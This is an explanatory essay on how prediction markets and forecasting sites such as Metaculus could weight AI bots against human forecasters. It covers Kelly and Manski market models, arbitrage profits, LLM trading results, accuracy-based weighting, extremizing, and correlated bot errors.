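Reading a market price as the wealth-weighted mean of traders' beliefs assumes Kelly betting. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2006) showed that we can infer much less from a price if traders care only about expected dollars and have limited budgets.

Such a trader spends the whole budget on Yes if their forecast is above the price π, and on No if it is below. Let s be the share of all the money that goes to Yes. The Yes side can buy s/π contracts and the No side (1 − s)/(1 − π). Every Yes contract needs a No contract opposite it, so the two amounts must be equal, which means s = π. A price of 70% therefore shows that traders with 70% of the money have forecasts above 70%, but it doesn't show how far above.

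The average forecast could then be almost anywhere between 49% and 91%. It is near 49% if the Yes buyers are all just above 70% and the No buyers are all at 0%, and near 91% if the Yes buyers are all at 100% and the No buyers are all just below 70%. The price is always the midpoint of the possible range.

Under these assumptions, the bot with $1,000 moves the price to 52.6%, its share of the money, rather than 60.5%. The price would be the same if the bot's forecast were 95% instead of 70%. With only $100, the bot would not move the price, because the people would take the other side of its bet at 50 cents.

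Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* with conditions under which the price equals the mean forecast, and showed that the two are usually close in a broad class of models. The result depends on how much traders dislike risk and how widely their forecasts differ. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, likewise traced Manski's gap between the price and the mean forecast to the assumption that traders don't mind risk.

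That assumption is hard to sustain over time. A trader who repeatedly bets everything on events with a 70% chance of happening has less than a 3% chance of surviving ten bets, so most of the money should end up with more cautious traders. Bots are a partial exception, because an owner can program one to bet recklessly and refill its account whenever it runs out of money.

Another reply is that Manski's point matters less than it seems. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) argued that the case for prediction markets is that prices predict events well, and that Manski did not offer a better way to combine forecasts. This is fair if accuracy is the only concern. But to work out how far bots have moved a price, someone would need to know not only the bots' forecasts and money but also how each bot decides what to stake, and exchanges don't publish that.

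### What arbitrage bots earn

The best-known figure for automated profits on Polymarket, about $40 million in a year, comes from *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025). The paper looks for arbitrage, meaning combinations of trades that make money whatever happens. If Yes costs 55 cents and No costs 42, a trader who buys both pays 97 cents and is sure to receive a dollar. Buying Yes on every candidate in an election works the same way if the contracts together cost less than a dollar.

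For markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025, they estimated profits of $39.6 million. About $10.6 million came from trading Yes and No on the same outcome, and $29 million came from trading across the outcomes of one event. Trading on links between separate markets, such as who would win the presidency and by how much, made only about $95,000. The top account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, and the top ten accounts made about a fifth of the total.

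The $40 million is an estimate of arbitrage profits made by both humans and bots. Saguillo and colleagues did not identify which accounts were bots, though they noted "bot-like behaviour" in the trading frequency of some of the biggest accounts.

The earlier estimate may also be far too high as a measure of risk-free profit. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) applied stricter criteria to the same twelve months and found $291,424 in profit. The earlier estimate treated an account's trades within about an hour as one operation and allowed the account to leave out unlikely outcomes. The 2026 paper counted a profit only if the trader completed the full set of positions within ten minutes, or bought contracts and within about ten seconds used a Polymarket tool that converts certain sets of No contracts into cash and Yes contracts.

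They left out trades of Yes against No on the same outcome, because Polymarket keeps both in a single order book. In a week of data from May 2026, they found that the two sides mirrored each other except for 20 isolated glitches. Since the definitions differ so much, neither number disproves the other, but anyone quoting $40 million should say that it includes trades that carried some risk.

Gebele and colleagues found $1.12 million over their whole dataset. The typical profit on a conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026, as one would expect if more bots were competing for the same mistakes.

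Arbitrage makes prices consistent, so that the chances they imply for all the candidates in an election add up to about 100%, but it doesn't show who will win. A complete set of positions pays the same whoever wins, so the arbitrageur's money doesn't favor any candidate. The profits become a problem for wealth weighting only when the bot's owner bets them on a forecast.

### What happens when language models trade

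*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. All six lost money, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for a version of Grok 4.1. Together they lost about $14,400 of their $60,000. Another Grok model was up 15.5% in early February but ended down 20%, so a few weeks of gains are weak evidence that a model trades well.

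The same models lost only 1.1% on average during a month on Polymarket, where they could choose from all the markets instead of a fixed list of 29 series. The loss was smaller partly because they traded less. One model made no trades and another made 18.

These bots had only web search, notes and a standard prompt, without the elaborate scaffolds of the best tournament bots, and all six models are now out of date. Trading also has costs that a forecasting contest doesn't. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that bought and soon sold lost money even if the price had not moved.

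Newer models have not clearly done better. In *ForecastGym* (November 2026), four models made forecasts without seeing the market price, and a fixed rule turned their forecasts into trades.

| Model | Trades | Profit per dollar if sold at the next checkpoint | Profit per dollar if held until the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 231 | −13.8 cents | −5.7 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 278 | −12.4 cents | −3.7 cents |
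| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 214 | −12.7 cents | −3.8 cents |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 224 | −10.9 cents | −5.4 cents |

The figures in the last column are very uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Terra runs from a loss of 29 cents to a gain of 19, and the others are about as wide. The losses from selling early are better established, since only DeepSeek's interval includes zero, and it barely does.

None of this contradicts the finding that the best bots forecast about as well as the best people. A bot exactly as accurate as the market price breaks even before costs. To profit, it needs information the price doesn't already reflect, which a language model without search is unlikely to have. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models about 3,000 past Polymarket questions without access to news. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, the four Claude models had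 Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Using the overall share of Yes outcomes as the forecast for every question would have scored about 0.216.

Company founders report very different results. One told Alexander that their AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another said their company was beating the stock market by 25% and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believed them, but they have forecasts to sell, and people whose bots lost money are less likely to mention it at a conference.

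The Kalshi claim is at least arithmetically possible. With average luck, a small trader who correctly estimates 70% when the price is 50% would need about 133 consecutive Kelly bets to multiply their money that much. Finding that many 20-point pricing errors is hard, and it gets harder as the bets grow large enough to move prices. When Alexander asked whether the bot could do it again, the founder said no, because it had already taken most of the easy money and similar bots were now competing for the rest.

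It is unclear how much of the trading on these exchanges is automated. Chepkova reports that 14 of the 20 most profitable Polymarket accounts are bots, based on "a simple review" of the public leaderboard, but does not explain how the bots were identified. Nobody appears to have verified the number, and even a correct count of the top 20 would not give the bots' share of all trading. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), which covers 2.48 million Polymarket wallets, also cautions that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one.

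Indirect evidence suggests that some successful traders rely heavily on automation. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) followed wallets that looked like candidates for skilled trading. In about a week of October 2026, 971 of them made 3.4 million purchases and sales, or several hundred a day per wallet, which is more than people make by hand. But the count doesn't distinguish bots that forecast events from bots that only quote prices or look for arbitrage.

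### How well traders correct a bot's mistakes

Anyone who knows better than a bot can make money by betting against it. If the bot with $1,000 has pushed the price to 60.5% and the true chance is 50%, a No contract costs 39.5 cents and is worth 50 cents on average, an expected return of 27%. That return should attract other traders, who can bet against the bot without having to persuade a site's staff that it is wrong.

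Correcting the price can take a lot of money, though. To bring it back to 52%, Kelly bettors who put the event at 50% would have to add $8,100, nine times the bot owner's deposit. Without new money, the bot's losses will bring the price back, but only after about 26 questions, or half a year in a market with one new question a week. With a one-off question, such as whether Congress will pass a particular AI law by 2028, there are no earlier questions on which the bot could lose its money.

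Another problem with distant questions is that traders' money is tied up until the outcome is known. If an event has a 50% chance of happening and the market prices it at 52%, buying No has an expected return of about 4%. That would be excellent over a week, but over two years it is only about 2% a year, with a large risk of losing the stake, so very few people would make the trade.

Traders sometimes leave guaranteed profits uncollected when they would have to wait for the money. Gebele and colleagues examined sample hours on Polymarket in April and May 2026 and found 2,098 pricing errors of a kind that traders could turn into cash only after the event was settled, and 36 of a kind they could cash in sooner. Of the 624 cases in which they studied how long errors lasted, 366 spanned almost the whole hour. If traders leave risk-free profits uncollected for that long, they can't be expected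 to correct every pricing error that depends on a judgment about politics.

More money seems to improve accuracy in some markets. An analysis in Asterisk found that Kalshi and Polymarket markets with higher trading volume were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but it found no statistically significant relationship for shorter markets. Its author runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so competes with prediction markets, but the result for longer markets favors those competitors. The result is a correlation, and the busier markets may have had easier questions.

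### Pools that weight bots by their stakes

In a wagering mechanism, each participant submits a probability and a stake instead of trading, and the operator weights each probability by its stake. Once the outcome is known, participants who scored better than the others gain and those who scored worse lose, in proportion to their stakes.

Under an older design, a participant who cared only about the expected payout would stake either nothing or as much as possible. That makes the stakes poor weights, because a bot with a tiny advantage and a bot with a huge one would stake the same. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, fix this with a charge that rises with the square of the stake. A participant with stake w receives

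w × (own score − others' score − c × w),

where c is a constant the operator chooses. If A is the participant's expected advantage over the others, the expected payout is wA − cw², which is highest at w = A/(2c). A bot that expects twice the advantage should therefore stake twice as much, and one that expects to do worse than the others should stake nothing. Honest forecasts also pay best, because the participant's own probability affects only their own score, and that score is a proper one.

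With c = 0.5 and a score of 1 minus the Brier score, the best stake is the expected advantage. Treat the people in the earlier example as one forecaster at 50% and the bot as another at 70%. By the bot's forecast, its expected score is 0.79 and the people's is 0.75, so it stakes 0.04. By the people's forecast, their expected score is 0.75 and the bot's is 0.71, so they also stake 0.04. The combined forecast is therefore 60%, regardless of how much money each has. If 70% is the true rate, the people will lose on average, and if they learn from their payouts, they will stake less on later questions. The combined forecast then moves towards 70%.

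This avoids some of the problems with market wealth, since neither a large deposit nor a fortune from cryptocurrency contracts changes the best stake. But the operator needs some money because the payouts don't always balance. With these settings, the operator could have to pay out as much as 0.5 score units on a question, however many participants there are.

Luo and colleagues tested the design with four open language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each one to set the stake based on the model's internal state. In one test, four copies of a medical model answered research questions, and one copy, chosen at random each time, was given a relevant abstract. The stake-weighted answers were 87.0% accurate, against 71.7% for a plain average. A method with central access to every model's internal state reached 87.8%. The copies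 had learned to stake a lot when they had the abstract and almost nothing when they didn't.

The gains were smaller when four different models answered without extra information. On medical exam questions, stake weighting reached 81.2%, compared with 76.5% for the plain average and 79.8% for the best single model. On a general-knowledge test, stake weighting reached 86.8%, slightly below the best single model's 87.2%.

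Most of these tests used questions with known answers, and the one forecasting test used artificial events. No people took part. The networks used many resolved examples of the same kind of question to learn when to stake, and such examples would be hard to collect for forecasts about AI policy.

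## Weighting by past accuracy

A forecasting site can weight forecasters directly by their past accuracy, without waiting for money to change hands. For years, Metaculus computed a Metaculus Prediction alongside its Community Prediction, giving more weight to forecasters with better records. It retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024. The gain from weighting was small. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives scores of 0.122 and 0.127, respectively, across all questions and notes that the difference can be larger in some categories, including AI.

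Those scores come from crowds of people. Weighting could matter more with bots, because some match the Pros and many others make a combined forecast worse.

### How the Community Prediction treats frequent updates

The Community Prediction weights forecasts by recency, not past accuracy. Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the nth forecast a weight proportional to e^√n. It then publishes the weighted median, the forecast with half the total weight on each side.

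On a question with 100 forecasters, the weights work out as follows:

| Forecasts | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Newest 5 | 24% |
| Newest 10 | 43% |
| Newest 20 | 69% |
| Newest 50 | 96% |

Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about √N forecasters must enter or update a forecast to substantially change the result of a question that already has N forecasters. For a question with 100 forecasters, that is about 10. The result can therefore change in response to news, while a single odd forecast has little effect.

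Suppose 80 people put an event at 70% and 20 bots put it at 40%. If the bots resubmit their forecasts every morning and the people rarely update theirs, the bots hold the newest 20 places and 69% of the weight, so the Community Prediction is 40%. If the bots forecast once at the start and all the people forecast later, the bots hold 0.2% of the weight and the Community Prediction is 70%. The bots' schedule determines the result regardless of their accuracy.

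Frequent updates are useful when a bot has read the latest news. But the formula uses only the order of the forecasts, so a bot that resubmits yesterday's number without checking anything also moves to the front of that order.

A second rule has a similar effect. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster renews it. On a question that stays open for 100 days, someone who forecasts on day 1 and doesn't renew drops out of the aggregate around day 11. A bot that runs every morning can renew its forecast each time and stay in the aggregate.

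But not all bots update often. Metaculus (2026) told bot makers that the main bot tournaments don't require updates, while bots in the Market Pulse tournament are expected to revise their forecasts continuously. To count both kinds, a site could give bots as a group a fixed share of the weight and apply the recency formula separately within each group.

### Whether bots count

Metaculus leaves bots out of all its aggregates by default. Where a question does count them, the sidebar shows the label "Include Bots".

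In September 2025, a contributor to the site's code proposed reversing the default so that bots would count on every new question, with existing questions left unchanged (lsabor, 2025). The objections on the proposal's page were practical. Some of Metaculus's software used the "include bots" setting to identify questions from the bot tournament, so it would have misclassified ordinary questions as tournament ones. Bot makers had been practicing on certain live questions, and their practice forecasts might have needed removing. Some automatically written questions asked whether the Community Prediction would rise, so bots would have been forecasting a number they helped to set. One developer suggested waiting until January 1, and another approved the code but wanted the product team's agreement first.

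Metaculus excludes bots by default, according to its FAQ, but doesn't appear to have published a decision on the proposal or any reasons. One plausible reason is that Metaculus uses the "human community prediction" as a benchmark for bots, and the comparison would mean less if the benchmark included the bots' own forecasts.

### Turning scores into weights

Exponential weights is a standard way to weight forecasters by past accuracy. Each forecaster starts with some weight. After each question, the site multiplies that weight by e^(η × log score), where η is a learning rate the site chooses. It then divides all the weights by their total so they add up to 100%.

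With η = 1 the rule becomes very simple, because e raised to the log score is just the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Take the people at 50% and the bot at 70% from the market example, with starting weights of 90% and 10%, and suppose the event happens:

| | People | Bot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Multiplied by the probability given to Yes | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
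| Divided by the total | 86.5% | 13.5% | 100% |

In the Kelly market, the people ended up with $865.40 of the $1,000 and the bot with $134.60, which are the same shares. The total of 0.52 is also the market price. The market multiplies and divides as the site does, so by the formula that Beygelzimer and colleagues proved, a trader's share of the money equals their exponential weight after any number of questions.

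A site can therefore reproduce an ideal market without any money. The match breaks down in several situations:

- Traders bet more or less than the full Kelly amount. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 traders each bet a fifth of it. Money stayed more evenly spread than under full Kelly betting, and the price depended more on recent events, as if each past event counted 4% less with every new one.
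- A trader is rich enough to move the price and takes this into account. The model assumes that traders treat the price as given.
- Trades on a question happen at many different prices. The model has a single price at which supply equals demand.
- Markets overlap, so that money tied up in one is not available for the next.
- Traders deposit or withdraw money, or pay fees.
- The site publishes a median, as Metaculus does. The match holds only for a weighted mean.

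A site that simply adds up log scores favors forecasters who skip questions, because log scores are never positive. Suppose a bot answers 297 questions and a person answers 99, both with an average log score of −0.5. The bot's total is −148.5 and the person's is −49.5, so the bot would get practically no weight even though the two are equally accurate. In a market, a trader who sits out keeps the same share of the money. To match this, the site has to give anyone who skips a question the same score as the aggregate.

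### How much of a record is luck

A learning rate of 1 is too high for most forecasting sites. Suppose two forecasters are equally good, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 30 points per question. After 100 questions, a typical difference between their totals is 300 points, or 3 units of log score. Exponential weights would give one of them 20 times the other's weight because of luck. With a learning rate of 0.1, the ratio would be 1.35.

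The market's guarantee carries over when η = 1. If 173 bots start with equal weights, the aggregate's total log score can't fall more than ln 173, or 5.2, behind the best bot's. Over 297 questions, that is less than 2 points per question on Metaculus's scale. But a combination of bots can do better than the best single bot. On the questions shared with the Pros in spring 2026, the top bot alone trailed the Pro team by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by about 2 (Metaculus, 2026). Exponential weighting tends to eventually put nearly all the weight on one forecaster, which removes the benefit of combining forecasts.

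Statisticians deal with noisy records by shrinking them towards the average. If a forecaster has answered n questions, the site multiplies their average score, measured against other forecasters, by n/(n + k). The constant k is the variance caused by luck on one question divided by the variance in true skill between forecasters. If luck has a standard deviation of 30 points and true skill one of 5 points, k is 900/25, or 36. A forecaster who has averaged 10 points better than the others then gets these estimates:

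| Questions answered | Estimated skill |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 points |
| 30 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 7.4 points |
| 297 | 8.9 points |

A site can also shrink the weights themselves toward equality, for example by dividing half the total weight equally and the other half according to past accuracy. In a group of ten, each forecaster would then have a weight of at least 5%.

Even so, an equal-weighted average is often hard to beat. Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle, and the usual explanation is that errors in estimating the weights reduce accuracy more than better weights would improve it.

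### Picking the best few

A site could keep only its best forecasters instead of calculating precise weights. A Metaculus employee tested this on 1,033 yes-or-no questions that each had at least 50 forecasters. For each question, the employee ranked participants by the reputation they had before it opened, took the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30, and combined their forecasts with the usual recency-weighted median.

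The best few forecasters never clearly beat the full crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters they did worse on average. The top five did worse even than the rest of the crowd. Groups of 20 or more top forecasters usually beat the remaining forecasters, but only on questions with fewer than 200 participants. Dropping the forecasters with the worst reputations made the aggregate slightly less accurate. The Metaculus Prediction, which kept all forecasters but weighted them by track record, beat the other methods in most comparisons.

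This is weaker evidence against selection than it looks. The scores covered the whole time each question was open, and a large crowd updates more often than five busy experts, whose forecasts may have become outdated. The reputation score also started every newcomer slightly below average, so "the worst" included many people who were just new.

For bots, selecting the most accurate forecasters seems to help. Metaculus tested bot teams of every size from 1 to 10 and then larger ones, adding bots in order of their scores on separate questions. Accuracy fell after about ten bots and levelled off at around 50. A team of four scored highest, but the differences among the smallest teams were too noisy to identify the best size. Most of the 173 bots therefore added nothing to an equal-weighted combination or made it worse.

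### Extremizing

An average of forecasts is often too cautious. Suppose two people start from 50%, find separate and equally strong pieces of evidence, and each arrive at 70%. The average of their forecasts is 70%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and reach 84%.

To correct for this, forecasters push the average away from 50%, which they call extremizing. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, used the formula

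p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where p is the average forecast and a is a constant above 1. They set a at 1.5 for ordinary forecasters, which turns 70% into 78%, and at 1.32 for elite ones, which turns it into 75%. A forecast of 50% stays where it is.

The Community Prediction might gain from some extremizing. In an analysis for the Metaculus Journal, forecasts more confident than the Community Prediction tended to improve it, and less confident ones tended to worsen it.

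Moving a combined forecast further from 50% is riskier with bots than with human forecasters. If twenty bots read the same three news articles and all forecast 70%, the right combined forecast may well be 70%. Raising it to 78% would count the same evidence more than once.

Extremizing can also cause an error when forecasters share a starting point other than 50%. According to the Metaculus Journal, around 60% to 70% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve No, so a sensible bot that knows nothing about a particular question might forecast 33%. If every bot does this, extremizing with a = 1.5 lowers the average from 33% to 26%, even though none of them has any evidence about the event. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* proposes asking each forecaster what they expect the others' average forecast to be. The site uses the answers to help estimate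 the shared starting point, then pushes the aggregate away from that instead of from 50%. In the paper's experiments, this improved calibration, meaning that events happened at rates closer to those forecast.

### Markets against weighted polls

The best evidence on how these methods compare with markets comes from an all-human forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015.

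In an experiment reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants to either a prediction market or a poll that asked for probabilities. Participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Some poll participants worked in teams, which had up to 15 members according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll forecasts. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to accurate forecasters, and then recalibrated the result. The team polls' lead was largest in the early stages of long-running questions.

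That market used an order book, in which traders deal with one another, as on Kalshi and Polymarket. Atanasov and colleagues later found that a market with an automated trader, always ready to buy or sell, gave more accurate prices, especially on questions with little activity. They used this design when they compared markets with polls again on 136 questions in the tournament's final season.

They also compared ordinary forecasters with an elite, mostly people who had ranked in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season. In the polls, the formula used only the more recent forecasts, gave the most accurate forecaster 13 to 16 times the weight of the median one, and extremized the result. The researchers fixed these settings using earlier seasons, so the final season was a fair test. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, twice the scale used for yes-or-no questions elsewhere:

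| | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Weighted team poll | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The polls scored 0.015 better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The data were consistent with anything from a 0.005 lead for the markets to a lead of about 0.035 for the polls. The elite's advantage of 0.045 was much clearer (p < 0.001), even though the ordinary crowds were three times as large.

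Choosing good forecasters also mattered more than the formula. A plain average of the elite's forecasts scored 15% better than the full formula applied to ordinary forecasters. In the Metaculus test, the best few didn't beat the crowd, but they were a quite different group. The tournament's elite had proved themselves over whole seasons of competition, and in the polls they worked in teams. Metaculus's "best" were whichever strong forecasters had happened to answer a question.

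The elite comparison is weaker because the researchers did not assign those forecasters at random. Of 107 people who were already in the elite, 85 chose the polls. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls*, avoided such differences by studying the same people both as traders and as forecasters who stated their beliefs. They reported "surprising informational value" in just asking people what they believed.

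The two systems identified elite forecasters equally well. Those who had qualified through market earnings were later about as accurate in polls as those who had qualified through poll scores. Among everyone else, rankings by market earnings were less consistent from one season to the next than rankings by Brier score. The researchers had expected this, because one large bet can account for much of a trader's gains or losses. Every trader in the tournament began with the same $10,000 in play money and had a season's worth of geopolitical questions to trade on. A bot's profits on a real exchange may reflect a fast connection or a large deposit, so they are an even poorer guide to its forecasting skill.

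### Why bots' records are hard to use

A person with a good record in the tournament was still the same forecaster a season later, but a bot's owner can replace the entire system behind the account without changing its name.

Metaculus names each of its own bots after the language model it uses, as in "metac-gpt-5-1-high+asknews", so each record belongs to one model. But an outside bot such as GreeneiBot2 can switch models without changing its name, and its record then comes at least partly from a model it no longer uses.

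Old records will usually underrate bots relative to people. Metaculus has estimated that the best language models were gaining about 0.9 points per question per month in its bot contests. If a bot always runs the newest model, its average score over the past year reflects models that were, on average, six months older, so it understates the bot's current accuracy by about 5 points. Old records can also overrate a bot if its owner stops maintaining it. A Metaculus bot built on OpenAI's o3 model came second in the tournament in the second quarter of 2025, but Metaculus's o3 bot finished outside the top 20 in spring 2026.

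A site could reduce the weight of a bot's old results whenever its owner reports an upgrade. Suppose a bot averaged +10 points over 100 questions, changed models, and has averaged −5 over 20 questions since. Its full record still averages +7.5. If the site counts the old results as only 25 questions' worth, the average drops to +3.3. But owners have a reason to report an upgrade only after a bad run, when they want those results to count less. Model companies can also update a model without the bot's owner doing anything.

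Another option is to gradually reduce the weight of all old results. If each past question's weight falls by 4% with every new question, the record never contains more evidence than about 49 equally weighted questions. With a standard deviation of 30 points per question, the average then has a margin of error of about 8 points. A longer record would reduce that error, but more of its results would come from older versions of the bot.

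The spring 2026 contest shows how severe this trade-off is. The bot team's gap of 1.25 points had a margin of error of 3.62 points either way, from 99 questions. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing it to 1.25 points would take

99 × (3.62 / 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions.

That is more than eight seasons at the spring rate, or nearly three years at three seasons a year. A bot that keeps up with new models gains 0.9 points a month, or 1.25 points in about six weeks, so the gap will have changed long before anyone can measure it.

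Starting from equal weights, exponential weighting with a learning rate of 1 would nevertheless have given the Pros 78% of the weight and the bots 22% after the spring result. If the true gap were at one end of the interval, the expected result over 99 questions would produce weights of more than 100 to 1 in the Pros' favor. At the other end, the weights would be about 10 to 1 in the bots' favor. Equal weights for the two teams are easier to defend than any of these weightings.

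A new bot has no record. Giving it no weight could waste an excellent forecaster, but an average weight would let the owner of a bad bot start again under a new name. The Metaculus Prediction started newcomers slightly below average, which is a reasonable compromise. For people, other information can help fill the gap. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* studied how well personal characteristics and past performance predict accuracy, and Atanasov and colleagues' formula included scores from tests of intelligence and political knowledge, though it gave them less weight than past accuracy. The closest equivalent for a bot is its language model. Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same prompt in spring 2026, and a site could use such results to make a first guess about a newcomer running one of those models. The guess would be rough, because the code around the model also makes a large difference.

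Skill also varies by topic, but separate records for each topic are soon too short to be useful. The 297 scored questions in the spring tournament covered 17 categories, with about 17 questions in each. An average over 17 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points, far more than most real differences between good bots. A site can shrink a bot's record on, say, elections towards its overall record, just as it shrinks a short record towards the average. But researchers who combine expert judgments have warned that performance weights work less well when the test questions differ from the ones that matter. A bot's record on quarterly car deliveries, for example, may be a poor guide to its forecasts of AI legislation.

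Finally, bots answer far more questions than people do. In spring, bots answered up to 297 scored questions and the Pros at most 99. If a site weights forecasters by their total scores, as Metaculus does when it ranks tournament entrants, a bot can overtake a better human forecaster just by answering everything. Weighting by average score avoids this, but shrinkage gives bots back some of the advantage. In the earlier example, a bot that averages +10 over 297 questions gets an estimate of 8.9 points, while a person with the same average over 30 questions gets 4.5. The site has good reason to be more confident about the bot, but people with full-time jobs will rarely build up records that long, so the best of them will tend to get less weight than they deserve.

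### Paying for what a forecaster adds

All the weights so far depend on a forecaster's individual accuracy. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed basing each forecaster's weight on how much worse the aggregate would be without them.

Their method begins by scoring the crowd's average forecast on each past question. For yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 minus 100 times the squared error, so a forecast of 50% gets 75. The method then removes one forecaster, recalculates the average and scores it again. That forecaster's contribution is the score with them minus the score without them, averaged over all the questions they answered. Anyone whose contribution is zero or negative gets no weight on new questions, and the others get weights in proportion to their contributions.

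Suppose nine people put an event at 60%, a bot joins them, and the event happens.

| Bot's forecast | Bot's own score | Crowd's score without the bot | Crowd's score with the bot | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84 | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| 90% | 99 | 84 | 86.3 | +2.3 |

If the event doesn't happen, the bot at 90% contributes −3.7. The bot at 60% contributes 0 whether or not the event happens. It could maintain a respectable record for years by agreeing with everyone, and a site that weighted by accuracy would give it more weight for doing so.

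Budescu and Chen expected contributions to work better than ordinary track records because people's forecasts are highly correlated. On many questions nearly everybody does well or nearly everybody does badly, so it is hard to tell from those questions who knows more. A high contribution comes from being right when most of the crowd is wrong. They tested the method on a site where 1,233 volunteers had forecast 104 current events, using the 420 who had forecast at least ten. Weighting by contribution beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. They got similar results with professional economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank over 53 quarters.

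The analysis in the Metaculus Journal recalculated the Metaculus Community Prediction without each forecaster in turn, and more than 90% of contributions changed its Brier score by no more than 2%. Better forecasters tended to improve the aggregate more, but the relationship was loose. Among people whose average Brier score was about 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, roughly as many helped the aggregate as harmed it.

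A poor forecaster can improve a crowd's average by moving it closer to the truth. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60%, nine people say 90%, and a bot says 5%. The bot's forecast is much worse than anyone else's, but including it lowers the average from 90% to 81.5%, which is closer to the true chance.

The same example shows how contribution weights can fail. If this pattern repeated on every question, removing any one of the nine people would slightly improve the average, so all nine would have negative contributions. The method would drop them and give the bot all the weight, making the aggregate 5%, even though the best weight for the bot is about 35%. A contribution measures the effect of one forecaster at the current weights, so it is a better guide to small changes than to large ones. Such an extreme result is unlikely in a big crowd with varied opinions, but a site with ten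 bots and a handful of people should limit how far the weights can move at once.

Some bot makers already choose models for what they add to a combined forecast. Nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in spring 2026, combines several language models and includes Grok because Grok's errors correlate weakly with those of the others. Metaculus has suggested testing teams of strong bots that complement one another, since a bot that excels in one niche can rank too low overall to make a team chosen by score.

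A site could also measure how much bots contribute as a group by computing its aggregate with and without them and comparing the scores once the questions resolve. This would test whether to count bots in the Community Prediction more directly than a contest between bots and Pros, because a bot team that loses to the Pros can still improve the combined forecast if it makes different mistakes.

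## How much weight bots deserve when they share errors

If a site gives every forecaster one vote, bots will outvote people wherever they are the majority. This is a problem unless the bots' evidence and errors are independent. Many bots run on the same few language models and read the same news, so they tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. A hundred such bots can be worth little more than one, and their combined weight should reflect that.

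### What a hundred similar bots are worth

Averaging forecasts only cancels errors that differ. If one forecaster is 10 points too high and another is 10 points too low, their average is right, but if both are 10 points too high, so is the average. The error correlation measures how much forecasters tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions. At 0 their errors are unrelated, and at 1 they rise and fall together.

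Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much correlated forecasters are worth. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, each with an error variance (average squared error) of v, and every pair has an error correlation of r. The average of their forecasts then has an error variance of

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m fully independent forecasters would have an error variance of v/m. The two are equal when m is

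n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective number of forecasters in a group is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the group's size and r is the correlation between its members' errors. As an illustration with assumed rather than measured correlations, 100 bots with a correlation of 0.8 count as 100/80.2, or about 1.25, independent forecasters, while 20 people with a correlation of 0.3 count as 20/6.7, or about 3.

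| Number of forecasters | Effective number if r = 0.8 | Effective number if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 2.70 |
| 20 | 1.23 | 2.99 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 3.26 |
| No limit | 1.25 | 3.33 |

The effective number of forecasters cannexceed 1/r, so going from 10 bots to 100 adds only about 0.03 of a forecaster. Adding one person to a small human group increases the effective number far more.

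If the bots' errors are uncorrelated with the people's, the most accurate combination weights each group by its effective number. This gives the bots 1.25/(1.25 + 2.99), or about 29% of the weight. Weighting all 120 forecasters equally would give the 100 bots 83%.

| Bots' share of the weight | Error variance of the combined forecast (one person alone = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.335 |
| 29% | 0.236 |
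| 50% | 0.284 |
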